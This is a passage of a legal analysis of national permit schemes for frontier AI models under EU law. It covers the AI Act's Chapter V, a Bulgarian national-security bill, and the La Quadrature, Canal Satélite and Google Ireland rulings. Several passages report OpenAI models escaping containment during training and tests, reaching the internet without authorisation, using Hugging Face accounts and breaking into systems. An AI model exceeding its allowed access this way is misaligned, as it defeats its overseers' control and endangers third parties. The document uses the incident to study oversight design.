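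Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society, other organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell call on EU leaders to use the Commission's full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask for the capacity to check those declarations. Checking is especially difficult for models that only employees can use, because customers and outside researchers cannot test them and publish what they find.

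### What a national permit to run the model would add

The Act applies to an internal model only if the internal use counts as placing the model on the market. If it does, a national permit for that use would legally be a release permit, whatever the parliament called it, and the company could rely on Article 1(2)(e) and Chapter V just as a company that wanted to sell its model could. The permit would add only an official's decision before the first use, which is the part a court would be most likely to find incompatible with the EU's rules. The state would gain little, because the company would already have to notify the Commission, assess the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

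If the Act does not apply, the permit would add a great deal, because its requirements would not duplicate any duty under Chapter V. Without the permit, a company could run a model as capable as any on sale and not tell a public authority that it exists. The permit authority would learn about the model and could require the company to isolate it from the internet, monitor it and keep a way to switch it off.

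The company could still argue that the Act pre-empts the permit. Once it gives the model tools and an interface, it is running an AI *system*, so it could rely on Article 1(2)(a) and recital 1, which cover the use of AI systems as well as their sale. It would then be claiming that the Act imposes no duties on its model and also prevents the state from imposing any. Scholars who give the Act a broad reading accept that combination for systems in general. The argument is much less convincing for tests and research that the Act expressly excludes, so a permit limited to those would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one covering every internal use.

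The Commission's inquiries therefore affect how far member states can go with a permit of their own. If the Commission establishes that Chapter V covers internal models, it gains the power to act against companies like OpenAI, and national parliaments have much less room to require a permit. If the companies win, internal models stay outside Chapter V, and a state has a better case for regulating them itself. A parliament could prepare for both outcomes by exempting any use to which Chapter V applies. A company that wanted to avoid the permit would then have to accept the EU's duties, including supervision by the AI Office.

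It is less certain that a permit would have prevented the July incident. OpenAI had not enabled internet access for many of the environments involved, so an authority that read its plans beforehand might well have approved them. According to OpenAI, models had also found unauthorised ways on to the internet before the tests, during training in May, and an internal team noticed this late that month. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand how far the problem went. By 10 July the models were using Hugging Face accounts, but OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July.

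The conditions attached to a permit might have helped more than the approval itself. If a permit had required OpenAI to report every loss of containment within two days, an authority could have known about the problem about six weeks before the models reached Hugging Face, and could have suspended the permit. The law would have to define internal use broadly enough to include a model that acts on computer systems during training, because a definition that began with the first finished version would have missed everything that happened in May.

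The authority would also have to allow some dangerous experiments. OpenAI reduced the safeguards for its tests to find out what the models could do, and it uses the results to decide which safeguards a public version needs. A permit that made such tests slow or rare would deprive companies and regulators of evidence about the models. Licensing the facility, with strict rules on isolation and monitoring, would probably be better than requiring a new application for each test.

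### A model that runs abroad

All of this assumes that the model runs in the member state. Euronews reports that sceptics point out that most leading AI developers are based outside Europe, and they can run their internal models there too. If a research model running on servers in Texas broke into a hospital's computers in Lyon, a French permit law would not have applied to those servers, however strict it was.

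The Act might reach slightly further through Article 2(1)(c), which covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". Pistillo gives the example of a foreign provider that runs a research system outside the EU and shares the results with its staff, who use them in the EU. A break-in does not fit this wording well, because the hospital in Lyon is attacked by the model but does not use its output. The provision also concerns systems, not models, so even a successful argument under it would not by itself trigger the duties in Article 55.

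France could extend its permit to any model, anywhere in the world, that is able to attack computers on French territory. That would include every capable model that has an internet connection or might gain one, and French inspectors would have no power to enter data centres in other countries. The state could enforce the rule only against companies with interests in France, for instance by barring a company's products if it ran unlicensed models abroad. But this would make access to the French market depend on a permit, which raises the same objections as a release permit, and it would not affect a company with no French customers.

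A permit requirement could depend on where a company's employees are instead of where its servers are. If engineers in a Paris office gave instructions to a model in Texas, France could treat that as internal use on its territory. Article 2(1)(b) of the Act takes a similar approach to AI systems, covering anyone in the EU who uses one under their own authority, wherever it was developed. The company could respond by cutting off the Paris office's access, but the model in Texas could still reach computers in Lyon.

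The state can apply its ordinary law to harm that has already happened. The hospital could sue the company, and European courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. Criminal law is less useful because hacking offences usually require intent, and in a case like OpenAI's, the prosecutor might not find anyone who intended the break-in.

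## National security as the ground for a permit: the Bulgarian bill of September 2026

On 24 September 2026, ten opposition members of Bulgaria's parliament submitted a bill on the use and development of artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with matters such as training civil servants and encouraging investment, but one clause would let the government restrict AI services that threaten national security. A government defending a permit for frontier models might well rely on the same ground, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

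### The bill and its security clause

The sponsors belong to Democratic Bulgaria, which had submitted the bill the year before, according to the newspaper Sega. Article 14 of the 2025 text has the cabinet restrict by decree the use of "AI services from third countries that pose a risk to national security". The minister for e-government and the head of the State Agency for National Security would propose the decree. The Bulgarian words for "third countries" can also mean "third parties", but the explanatory memorandum uses them for researchers from abroad, so the sponsors probably meant countries. The 2026 bill also allows restrictions on certain systems if officials find a risk to national security, according to the news site Fakti.bg.

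Under the 2025 text, the decree binds state bodies, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that Bulgarian law treats as important for cybersecurity. It places no duty on the developer, who could keep selling the service to everyone else. The text sets no specific fine for ignoring the decree, so a power company that did so would apparently face the general penalty of 5,000 to 30,000 leva, or about €2,600 to €15,300.

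The largest fines are for withholding information. Very large online platforms would have to give the security agency the source code, technical documentation and training data of their recommendation systems, or pay between 1 and 5 million leva (roughly €0.5 million to €2.6 million). The 2025 text adds the models' parameters, but requires disclosure only after the head of the agency has designated a system as high-risk. The duty also covers AI that assesses visa and residence applications, but not frontier models as such.

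Fakti.bg also reports that the Ministry of Innovation and Digital Transformation would keep a public register of certain operators and suppliers. The state could use the register to identify them, but the register would not by itself give an official the power to turn them away. For most other breaches, companies would face fines of up to 50,000 leva.

The bill would let a member state restrict commercial AI services on national security grounds while the AI Act is in force, and some of the organisations it would bind are private companies. This makes it the closest test of the national security argument, although it would not create a permit regime for frontier models. It has no computing threshold, and no company would have to apply before training, running or releasing a model.

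The bill is not law, and parliament does not appear to have voted on it by early December. The lead committee did not approve the 2025 version, according to PAI Platform's *Bulgaria — Bill on the Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence*. The governing party, Progressive Bulgaria, plans to submit its own bill after January 2027, which would control high-risk systems and limit dangerous technologies, according to Fakti.bg's *A law to regulate artificial intelligence is being prepared*. The opposition's security clause will therefore probably become law only if the governing party adopts something like it. It may do so, since parliament passed cybersecurity amendments in February that included limits on high-risk technologies, according to BTA's *Parliament Adopts Conclusive Amendments to Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

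### What the treaty and the AI Act leave to the member states

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the EU must respect the essential functions of the state, and national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The EU therefore cannot tell Bulgaria which threats to take seriously or how to organise its intelligence services. The law is less clear when a state protects its security by regulating companies that EU law also regulates. The article *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* calls the scope of EU law in the field of surveillance technology "unclear and convoluted".

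Article 2(3) of the AI Act contains a general clause on national powers and an exemption for certain AI systems. Under the general clause, the Act does not affect "the competences of the Member States concerning national security". The clause preserves whatever powers the states already had, but it does not create new ones or take any particular product outside the Act.

The Act exempts AI systems that companies or governments sell, put into service or use *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes. It would not apply, for example, to a target-recognition system that the Bulgarian army commissioned for its own use. The European Commission describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for such purposes, but the exemption in the article itself depends on the purpose of the sale or use. Under recital 24, a system with both military and civilian purposes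 remains within the Act.

A frontier model that anyone can buy does not qualify for the exemption, even if an army is among the customers. The exemption also mentions systems but not models. A government defending a permit for commercial models would therefore have to rely on the general clause and show that its power over national security extends to blocking a product that Chapter V regulates.

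### The *La Quadrature du Net* ruling

The Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a similar claim in *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), decided on 6 October 2020. French law required telecoms companies and internet hosts to keep data about their users' communications for a year. For phone calls, this included who had called whom, when and from where, but not what they said. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and others challenged the rules before France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

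France and several other governments argued that EU law did not apply. They relied on Article 4(2) and on a clause that excludes state activities concerning security from the e-Privacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. The CJEU accepted that each state defines its own essential security interests, but held that the mere fact that a measure serves national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable".

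The Court then found that the French rules fell within the directive because they required communications companies to store their users' data, and the directive governs what those companies do with that data. The directive also lets states limit confidentiality to protect national security, on certain conditions. That provision would be pointless if every national security measure fell outside the directive.

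The Court held, however, that the directive does not apply to surveillance that a state carries out itself, as when an intelligence service intercepts calls with its own equipment and imposes no duties on the companies. The service must instead comply with national law, including the constitution, and with the European Convention on Human Rights.

Because the directive applied, the Court could examine whether France had gone too far. The CJEU's *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020) explains that the Court ruled out general and indiscriminate storage as a standing precaution, even for national security. A state facing a genuine and serious threat may order such storage, but only for as long as strictly necessary. SCL's *General retention of data is permitted only for national security concerns* (2020) notes that the state may extend the period if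 the threat continues.

Applied to AI, the ruling distinguishes what a state does itself from what it makes companies do. If Bulgaria's security agency runs its own model, or the government forbids ministries to use a foreign chatbot, that is largely the state's own activity. A permit requires a commercial developer to apply, hand over test results and wait for an answer, so a court would very likely examine it under EU law. The Bulgarian clause falls into both categories because it would bind ministries as well as private electricity companies.

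A government could respond by citing a 2006 judgment, in which the Court held that airlines' transfers of passenger data to the American authorities fell outside the data protection directive then in force, although the airlines were private companies. In *La Quadrature* the Court explained that that directive had excluded security-related processing no matter who carried it out. The AI Act's general clause also applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a government could argue that the distinction between states and companies does not matter here.

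The rest of the clause makes this argument difficult, because it refers to entities that member states have *entrusted* with national security tasks, such as a contractor that builds software for an intelligence service. OpenAI is not carrying out a task for the Bulgarian state when it sells a chatbot in Sofia, and requiring it to apply for a permit would not change that.

### Estonia's permits for Huawei equipment

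Estonia already requires telecoms operators to get a permit, on security grounds, before they install hardware or software in their networks, as described in Covington's *CJEU Advocate General indicates that communications network operators can lawfully be required* (2026). In 2022 the mobile operator Elisa Eesti applied to use equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. The authorities considered Huawei a high-risk supplier and granted only temporary permits, which in effect forced Elisa to remove the equipment by fixed dates. Elisa objected that the authorities had not shown that a risk existed or how likely it was, according to Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court*. An Estonian court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

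On 19 March 2026, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court to accept such restrictions in principle. But the authorities must assess the particular equipment, its intended use and the risks, and cannot rely on a general suspicion, according to the CJEU's *Advocate General Ćapeta* (2026). MediaLaws' *5G infrastructure, national security and EU constitutionalism* explains that she also followed earlier rulings that Article 4(2) does not place security measures outside EU law. Her opinion does not bind the judges, who do not appear to have ruled by early December.

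If the Court agrees with Ćapeta, governments will be able to cite Estonia's scheme, under which private companies must obtain a security permit. But the EU's telecoms code contains security requirements for national networks, so Estonia was pursuing an aim set out in EU law, which states were expected to act on. Chapter V of the AI Act gives national authorities no comparable role. The Estonian permit also concerns what operators install in their networks, and does not stop Huawei from selling phones to the public. In this respect, the Bulgarian clause is much closer to Estonia's scheme than a release permit would be.

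Governments could draw a bolder argument from a Lithuanian dispute. Lithuania had excluded companies from public contracts because it considered their foreign ties a threat. Advocate General Andrea Biondi concluded in September that EU procurement law did not apply to these security grounds, because they were separate from that law's own grounds for exclusion, but that the EU's general principles did apply (the CJEU's *Avocat général Biondi : l’exclusion des marchés publics* (2026)). A government could likewise argue that national security is a separate reason for refusing a model, and that Chapter V does not govern it.

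Two things weaken the comparison with Lithuania. Lithuania was choosing suppliers only for its public bodies, whereas a release permit controls what everyone in the country may buy. Chapter V of the AI Act also covers much of the same subject, because the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to public security.

### A general permit above a computing threshold

Suppose Bulgaria required its security agency to approve any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP before its release in the country. The government could defend this by citing *Campus Oil* (1984). In that case, the Court accepted that Ireland could make importers buy part of their petrol from a state-owned refinery, because a country without fuel cannot keep its essential services running. European rules on oil shortages already existed, but they did not guarantee that Ireland would have enough, so the Court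 allowed Ireland to adopt its own measure.

Chapter V gives no guarantee either, since a recall cannot retrieve weights that others have already copied. A government could reasonably say that it cannot be solely responsible for national security if it has to wait for the Commission to notice a danger.

Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* reports that several member states have similarly questioned whether the EU has the power to exclude high-risk suppliers, as a proposed EU cybersecurity law would let the Commission do. Their objection is supported by Ćapeta's view that the EU cannot decide what a state's security requires.

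A company would object to the permit as it would to any other release permit, arguing that it adds an approval stage for risks Chapter V already covers. The company would also argue that a state cannot avoid Chapter V just by calling those risks a matter of national security.

The threshold also selects models by size rather than by any threat they pose to Bulgaria. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because Estonia's scheme also covers harmless equipment, and Ćapeta's demand for a specific assessment applies to the decision on each application. But an agency that refused a model only because of its size would be acting on a general suspicion.

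Keeping an unlawful scheme in force can be expensive. ERR News' *Estonian state ordered to pay €300,000 over unlawful collection of communications data* reports that in November a Tallinn court ordered Estonia to pay two men €150,000 each because it had for years kept a general duty on telecoms companies to store communications data, despite court rulings against it. The court accepted that security could justify collecting some data, but not everyone's. A company shut out of a national market could claim far more.

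### An emergency power to stop one model

Bulgaria could instead let companies release models without a permit and give a minister the power to block a model in an emergency. For example, if the security agency learned that a criminal group was using a new model to attack Bulgarian hospitals, the minister could order the developer to block access from Bulgaria for 30 days and renew the order if the attacks continued.

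This power comes close to the exception in *La Quadrature*, because it responds to a genuine threat and lasts only as long as the threat does. The government could also explain why the Commission's powers are not enough. Bulgaria can ask the Commission to restrict a model but cannot require it to, and the Bulgarian agency may be unwilling to share secret intelligence with the Commission. In the Dutch Senate, Nicolaï had asked who could immediately end a threat from an AI system, and under this law that would be clear.

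The developer could reply that the EU legislature had already considered emergencies. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, national authorities can take provisional measures against dangerous AI *systems*, although the AI Office has taken their place in supervising many chatbots since July 2026. Chapter V gives member states no such power over models.

The practical objection is stronger. The attackers may well be in another country, where the order does not apply, and those in Bulgaria could disguise their location. The hospitals' security staff would also lose a tool that might help them repair the damage. If the developer has published the weights, the order would achieve almost nothing. The power would be more useful just before a release, if the agency already had evidence about the model. The minister could then hold back the launch, and the order would work like a permit requirement for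 that model alone.

The minister could not keep all the evidence secret. In Hungary, the authorities have expelled foreigners on national security grounds without telling them why, and security agencies' opinions bind the immigration office. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, argues that this is incompatible with EU law and cites a 2013 ruling that allows states to limit the right to an effective remedy only as far as strictly necessary. Under that ruling, a person must be told at least the essence of the reasons. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Strict Safeguards For National Security Exclusions*, Biondi also wanted companies in the Lithuanian case to receive reasons and courts to examine the classified material independently. The Bulgarian minister might therefore have to tell the developer that criminals were using its model against hospitals, but could perhaps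 withhold the intercepted messages that proved it.

The state might also have to pay compensation. Ćapeta thinks companies normally have no right to it when a security measure restricts how they use their property, unless the burden is disproportionate. But in June a Copenhagen court ordered the Danish state to pay the telecoms company TDC NET about $12 million for removing Huawei equipment, because the removal went beyond regulation (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*).

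An emergency power can also become permanent in practice. After *La Quadrature*, the Conseil d'État refused the French government's request to disregard the ruling, but accepted that the terrorist threat justified continued storage of the data, subject to regular review. The government then renewed the order annually. A minister could likewise keep renewing an order against a model whose risks never fully disappear, although most customers would probably have moved on to a newer model by then.

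### A permit for models with proven attack capabilities

A permit could apply only to models that tests show can break into well-defended computer networks or give substantial help with making a weapon. The government would then have evidence about the particular model, which is what both advocates general asked for. It could also argue that states have long licensed explosives and weapons without waiting for someone to misuse them. EU export rules let a member state require a licence for unlisted goods and software on public security grounds, though they cover exports from the EU, not sales inside it.

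This permit is more closely tied to national security than one based on computing power. In *La Quadrature*, the Court said national security includes protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country or directly threaten its population. A model that helps an untrained person make a biological weapon fits that description far better than a model known only to have taken a lot of computation to train.

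But developers have most of the test results before a release, and a law that applied only after a test had shown the capability would give them a reason to test less or to choose tests less likely to reveal that capability. The agency could test every large model itself, but developers would then have to submit them all and wait, much as they would under the general permit. In July, OpenAI's models broke into real systems during tests. If other leading models can do the same, even the narrower law would require permits for most of them.

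Limiting the permit to dangerous models strengthens the security case for it but does little to reduce the conflict with the AI Act. A developer could argue that Bulgaria had chosen exactly the models that the EU legislature most wanted the Commission to supervise.

Bulgaria could avoid much of that conflict by requiring the customer to get the permit, as Estonia does. The operator of a power grid would need approval before giving such a model access to its control systems, while the developer could still sell the model to everyone else. The government would have to defend the restriction as a security measure, because the AI Act also harmonises rules on the use of AI systems, but it could point to a specific network and danger. This permit would protect the grid from a model its own operator had installed, but not from one that attacked it from outside.

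## What any permit scheme must satisfy: the Canal Satélite ruling and data-centre permits

If a court decides that the AI Act leaves a permit to the member states, for example because training lies outside the Act, the permit must still comply with the EU treaties. The treaties protect trade between member states whether or not the EU has passed a law on the product.

Three treaty freedoms matter here. A company that sends model weights to a customer on a hard drive is moving goods. A company that lets customers in another country use its model over the internet is providing a service. A company that builds a data centre in another member state is using its freedom of establishment, the right to set up a business there. An American company can't normally rely on the last two freedoms, but its Irish subsidiary can, because the treaties protect companies formed under a member state's law and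 based in the EU.

A permit restricts these freedoms even if the authority approves every application, because the company has to wait. The state may justify the restriction with a public interest such as security or health, but the permit must be proportionate: it must help achieve its aim and go no further than necessary. The Court of Justice explained what this means for permits in a case about television decoders.

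### Spain's register of decoders

In January 1997 Spain required pay-TV operators to enter themselves and their decoders in an official register. The telecoms regulator could refuse registration, and before deciding it had to get a ministry report on whether the equipment met the technical rules. Operators had to register each new type of decoder separately. Anyone who sold an unregistered decoder committed a serious or very serious offence.

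The satellite company Canal Satélite Digital supplied decoders that were lawfully sold in Belgium and the United Kingdom. It won many Spanish customers without registering itself or the decoders, and asked Spain's Supreme Court to annul the decree that governed the register. According to *Court of Justice of the European Communities* (Pérez Gómez, 2002), the Spanish government replied that registration only informed the public and was not a condition for sale. The Supreme Court disagreed, and the Court of Justice accepted its reading of Spanish law.

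In *Canal Satélite Digital SL v Administración General del Estado* (2002), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Spain's prior-approval scheme restricted the free movement of both goods and services. But the Court did not rule out such schemes. Spain was implementing an EU directive on television signals that contained no administrative procedure, and the Court held that this omission did not prevent Spain from requiring prior approval.

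A government could quote that passage in defence of an AI permit, since Chapter V of the AI Act has no approval stage either. The comparison is weak for models the Act covers, because the television directive left enforcement to member states, whereas the Act gives it to the Commission. The passage is more useful for defending a permit that falls outside the Act.

The Court left the final decision to the Spanish judges but told them to examine the criteria for approval, whether other authorities had already made the same checks, whether later control would come too late, and how much delay and expense the procedure caused. Spain's Supreme Court then awarded the company €26.4 million in damages, partly because Spain had not notified its legislation to the Commission in advance (Brokelmann and Martínez Lage, 2004).

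### Criteria that companies know in advance

An authority must base its permit decisions on objective, non-discriminatory criteria that companies can know before they apply. A computing threshold clearly defines who needs a permit, but a clear rule for when the authority may refuse one is harder to write.

A law that lets the authority refuse a release permit because of "unacceptable risk" leaves almost everything to the official's judgment. A better law would name the tests and the pass mark. It could say that the authority must refuse if people without scientific training get much further in planning a biological weapon with the model than with a search engine, and define how much further. The authority could keep the exact questions secret, so that developers can't train a model to pass, and still publish what the tests measure. It would have to update the tests often, but could give companies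 notice before a new version applied.

A training permit has to rely on criteria about the company, because there is no finished model to test. The law could require the company to protect the weights to a set standard, isolate the training cluster from the internet, and provide a plan for testing checkpoints. Inspectors can verify all of this, so a training permit could do well on this point, unless parliament added a vague ground such as danger to society.

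The criteria must not favour domestic companies either. If a state set its threshold just above the largest model its own leading developer had trained, the law would look neutral but would burden only foreign companies. EU law also prohibits this indirect discrimination.

### Checks that another authority has already made

A permit is not necessary if it essentially repeats a check from another procedure, in the same member state or elsewhere in the EU. The Court also restated that a product lawfully on sale in one member state must be allowed on sale in the others without further checks, subject to the exceptions in EU law.

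Canal Satélite Digital could point to sales of its decoders in two other countries. A frontier developer could likewise point to sales in Portugal, but usually not to an official test there, because no authority has to approve a model before release and the company's own tests are not official. But if the AI Office had already evaluated the model for the same danger, a national authority would struggle to justify repeating that evaluation.

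Duplication would be a bigger problem if several states introduced release permits. If France had already tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, the Netherlands would normally have to take the French results into account and could require new tests only for something France had not examined. Companies would therefore have a reason to apply first to the most lenient authority.

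This objection is weaker against a training permit, because another state's authority has rarely inspected the same data centre. If the country's own cybersecurity regulator has already checked the site, the permit authority should use that regulator's findings instead of inspecting it again.

### When later control would come too late

Prior approval is necessary only if control afterwards would come too late to be genuinely effective. The Court told the Spanish judges to consider whether officials could find defects when checking the operator's declarations, and what dangers would follow if defects went unnoticed until the product reached customers. Most defects in a decoder do little harm before someone can repair or replace it.

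Publishing model weights is very different, because the developer cannot recall the copies and users can remove many of the model's safeguards by training it a little further. If researchers discover a month later that the model gives real help with a biological weapon, it is too late to act. This is the strongest argument for any kind of release permit.

The argument for prior approval is weaker for a model that its maker can still switch off. A state would have to explain why a duty to give notice and a power to suspend the service quickly were not enough. It could answer that some harm is immediate, since nobody can take back instructions a user has already saved. That may justify prior approval for models known to be extremely dangerous, but hardly for every model above 10^25 FLOP.

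A permit only for publishing weights would therefore be easier to justify than a general release permit, but it would still have to be effective. A Dutch refusal would protect nobody if people in the Netherlands could download the same weights from a server in California, and it would achieve little if equally capable weights were already available. The permit would work best against a company that planned to publish a new and unusually capable model from the Netherlands, which few companies could do.

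Whether an authority needs to act before training starts depends on what it wants to prevent. If it is concerned about dangerous capabilities, it would learn far more from a checkpoint two weeks into the run than from an application, and a check at that point would not come too late if the authority had the power to stop the run. A court could therefore reasonably find a permit based on predicted capabilities unnecessary.

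Theft and escape are better reasons for a training permit. An authority that finds a security hole on day 40 of training may not be able to tell who has already copied the weights. OpenAI's models found unauthorised ways on to the internet during training in May 2026, long before the break-in at Hugging Face. A state could therefore justify requiring advance approval of the site's security and isolation, but it would have to show why an inspection on the first day would not be enough.

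### Delay and cost

While a permit procedure runs, the product stays off the market or the chips sit idle. The Court held that the procedure's length, cost or unclear conditions must not deter companies from pursuing their business plans.

In the earlier example of a training run on 20,000 chips, a six-month decision would move the start from 1 March to 11 July, a delay of 132 days. Unless the company found other work for the chips, at €2 per chip per hour this would cost

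20,000 × 24 × 132 × €2 ≈ €127 million,

which is more than the €86 million for the run itself. But the company's board approved the run on 11 January, seven weeks before the planned start. An authority that received the application that day and decided within six weeks would cause no idle time at all.

A release permit could also fit into existing schedules. In the same example, training ends on 30 May and the company releases the model on 1 September, so the authority would have three months to test the model while the company ran its own tests. Later changes to the model could cause trouble, since the authority would need to decide which ones required a new test. If every small update needed approval, the permit would delay security fixes as well as new capabilities.

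### Prior approval for online services

The E-Commerce Directive (*Directive 2000/31/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2000) is a more specific obstacle to release permits. Article 4 forbids member states to require prior authorisation for the activity of an "information society service provider", or to impose "any other requirement having equivalent effect".

An information society service is one normally provided for payment, at a distance, by electronic means and at the individual request of the recipient. Access to a model through a programming interface meets all four conditions because the customer pays for usage, the model runs on remote servers, the data travels electronically, and each prompt is a request.

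A free chatbot probably qualifies too. In *Star Taxi App*, the Court of Justice held that the user of a service need not be the one who pays for it. Recital 18 of the directive also includes free services that are part of an economic activity. A company that gives away model weights to attract customers to its paid services is probably covered, but a university that publishes weights purely for research may not be.

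The outcome can change if the model is only part of a larger service. The Court had earlier treated Uber's app as part of a transport service, so Article 4 did not protect it. The same could happen to a model that steers driverless taxis, but not to an ordinary chatbot.

A court would probably regard the refusal of a model permit as having an equivalent effect, because the company could not provide the service it wanted to sell. A government might argue that its permit concerns the *model*, whereas Article 4 concerns the *activity* of the provider, and that the company could still run an online business and offer other models. This argument has some support in the wording.

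The exception in Article 4(2) is more promising because it allows permit schemes that do not specifically and exclusively target online services. *A service that puts taxi passengers directly in touch with taxi drivers* (2020), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains how the exception applied in *Star Taxi App*. Bucharest extended its permit requirement for taxi dispatchers to smartphone apps and fined the app's operator 4,500 lei, about €929. The Court held that Article 4 did not prevent the extension, because dispatchers who took bookings by telephone already needed the same permit.

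A state could copy this approach by requiring a permit for a model however the company supplies it, including on a hard drive or installed on a hospital's own servers. Bucharest, though, already regulated an established offline business, whereas customers use most frontier models online. A judge might suspect that parliament had mentioned hard drives only to get around Article 4. But the ban applies only to schemes that target online services *exclusively*, and some customers run models on their own machines, so the government would have a fair argument.

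A training permit mostly avoids Article 4, since a company that trains its own model is not answering a customer's request. But if a law required cloud companies, which rent out chips over the internet, to get permission before a customer could use those chips for a large run, it would very likely impose a prior authorisation on an online service. The state would face less legal risk if it required the developer to apply.

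### The Services Directive

A scheme that falls outside Article 4 may still have to meet the conditions of the Services Directive (*Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2006). Under Article 9, a permit scheme must not discriminate, must be justified by an overriding public interest, and must have an aim that no less restrictive measure could achieve. The article's main example of when a less restrictive measure is not enough is that an inspection afterwards would take place too late to be genuinely effective, which closely matches *Canal Satélite*.

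In *Star Taxi App* the Court added that a state cannot justify requirements that are technologically unsuited to the service. Bucharest's rules referred to passing bookings to drivers by two-way radio, although the app let passengers choose a driver themselves. An AI law could make a similar mistake by requiring companies to submit a model's source code as the main evidence of its behaviour. A model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, so officials could read all the code and learn little about whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

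Under Article 13 of the Services Directive, an application normally counts as approved if the authority misses its deadline. A state can choose a different arrangement if an overriding public interest justifies it. Automatic approval would defeat the purpose of a permit for frontier models, so parliament would have to write an exception and be ready to defend it.

### Providers in another member state

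Article 3 of the E-Commerce Directive makes a provider's home state responsible for supervising its online services, including those it offers in other member states. Those states may not restrict the services for reasons within the field the directive coordinates, which expressly includes authorisation requirements.

Austria tested the limits of this rule with a law on communication platforms. The law required Austrian and foreign companies alike to handle complaints about illegal content, publish regular reports and appoint a responsible person with sufficient German. Google, Meta and TikTok served Austria through Irish companies, which argued that the law could not apply to them.

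The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for the companies in *Google Ireland and Others* (2023). The e-Commerce Directive lets a state act against "a given" service from another member state, for example to protect public security. The Court held that this does not allow general rules for a whole category of services. A state must normally ask the provider's home state to act first, which it can do only if it knows who the provider is. General rules would also subject each company to the laws of both states, which the directive is meant to prevent.

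This is a serious problem for a general release permit. Suppose the Netherlands required approval for every model above 10^25 FLOP, and an American company offered its chatbot there through a subsidiary in Dublin. The Dutch authority could not apply the requirement to the subsidiary's online service, however dangerous the model was. The Court said that states may not adopt such general measures at all, so there is no need to examine whether they are necessary. The Dutch permit might then apply fully only to companies based in the Netherlands.

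The Court has since confirmed its approach. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU reaffirms principle of free movement of services* reports on the Court's May 2024 rulings against obligations that Italy imposed on online platforms and search engines based in other member states.

The directive does not protect a company that serves Dutch customers directly from California, because recital 58 excludes providers based outside the EU. The company could gain protection by running its European service from Ireland. Renting servers there would not be enough, because the directive locates a provider where it does business, not where its equipment is.

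Ireland is the state with the most power over a company that runs its European service from Dublin. An Irish permit covering models in every form of supply could control what the company's Irish subsidiary offers to the whole EU, which a Dutch permit could not. Ireland would still need to satisfy Article 4 and the tests in *Canal Satélite*. It would also risk losing companies that chose to base their European business there.

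The Netherlands could still act against a single model, but it would first have to show a serious and grave risk, ask Ireland to take measures, and tell Ireland and the Commission what it planned to do. In an emergency it could act at once and notify them as soon as possible. An order blocking one model during attacks on hospitals fits this procedure much better than a permit does. The request to Ireland might achieve little, though, because the Commission supervises models with systemic risk.

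A government probably could not avoid the procedure by saying that its permit serves national security. The directive lists national security among the reasons for acting against a given service, which suggests that the EU legislature expected states to use the procedure even when they act on that ground. The government could also argue that the model is a product, since the directive leaves safety standards for goods to other laws. That argument may work for weights on a hard drive, but it is unconvincing for a chatbot that runs only on the company's servers.

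### Permits that data centres already need

Companies already need official permission to build a large training site, usually planning permission and an environmental permit. The environmental permit may cover noise, cooling water and emissions from backup generators. Companies also need a connection to the electricity grid, which the grid operator can refuse or postpone if there is no capacity.

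These permits are generally lawful because they deal with the effects of the building, not with AI. A factory of the same size and power use faces similar questions. Article 4 of the E-Commerce Directive does not prohibit the permits because they do not target online services, and the AI Act does not regulate where companies may build. Checks after construction would often come too late, since a town can't easily restore farmland once a data centre stands on it.

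EU law can limit planning rules. In *Visser* (2018), a Dutch town kept shoe and clothing shops out of a retail park to protect its centre. The Court of Justice held that the Services Directive applied to this rule even though the dispute was purely Dutch. The town could keep the rule if it was non-discriminatory, necessary and proportionate. A zoning plan that excludes data centres may need a similar justification, but a shortage of land is a good one.

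The Netherlands goes further than ordinary planning control. Since 2022 it has barred new "hyperscale" data centres from most of the country, with exceptions mainly for areas in Groningen and North Holland. The government defined hyperscale centres as those that cover more than 10 hectares and have a grid connection of at least 70 megawatts.

This may sound like a strict limit on training, but it is not. Assume that each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, uses 1.5 kilowatts. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example then need 30 megawatts, less than half the Dutch figure. A site just below 70 megawatts could power about 46,700 chips, and in 90 days these could perform

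46,700 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.45 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is more than fourteen times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A company could also train for longer, use more efficient chips or connect several smaller sites.

To use planning law to prevent a 90-day training run of 10^25 FLOP, the state would have to limit each site to about 3,200 chips, or just under 5 megawatts. This limit would also block many data centres that store hospital records or run ordinary websites. It would not affect existing sites, where a company can replace old chips with faster ones without a larger grid connection.

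A full electricity grid may be a more effective obstacle than the hyperscale rule, since it can stop smaller projects too. On 17 June, Oualhadj and El Boujdaini asked how the Dutch government's plans for national computing power fitted with grid congestion, scarce land and the ban on hyperscale sites (*Vragen van de leden Oualhadj en El Boujdaini*, 2026). They also asked which obstacles the government would remove, and when. Their questions followed an American export decision that had cut off European users from two Anthropic models. Rijksoverheid reports that the cabinet is working on a broad approach to data centres. Dutch planning rules may therefore become looser, which would make them less useful for slowing AI down.

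### When a building permit becomes an AI rule

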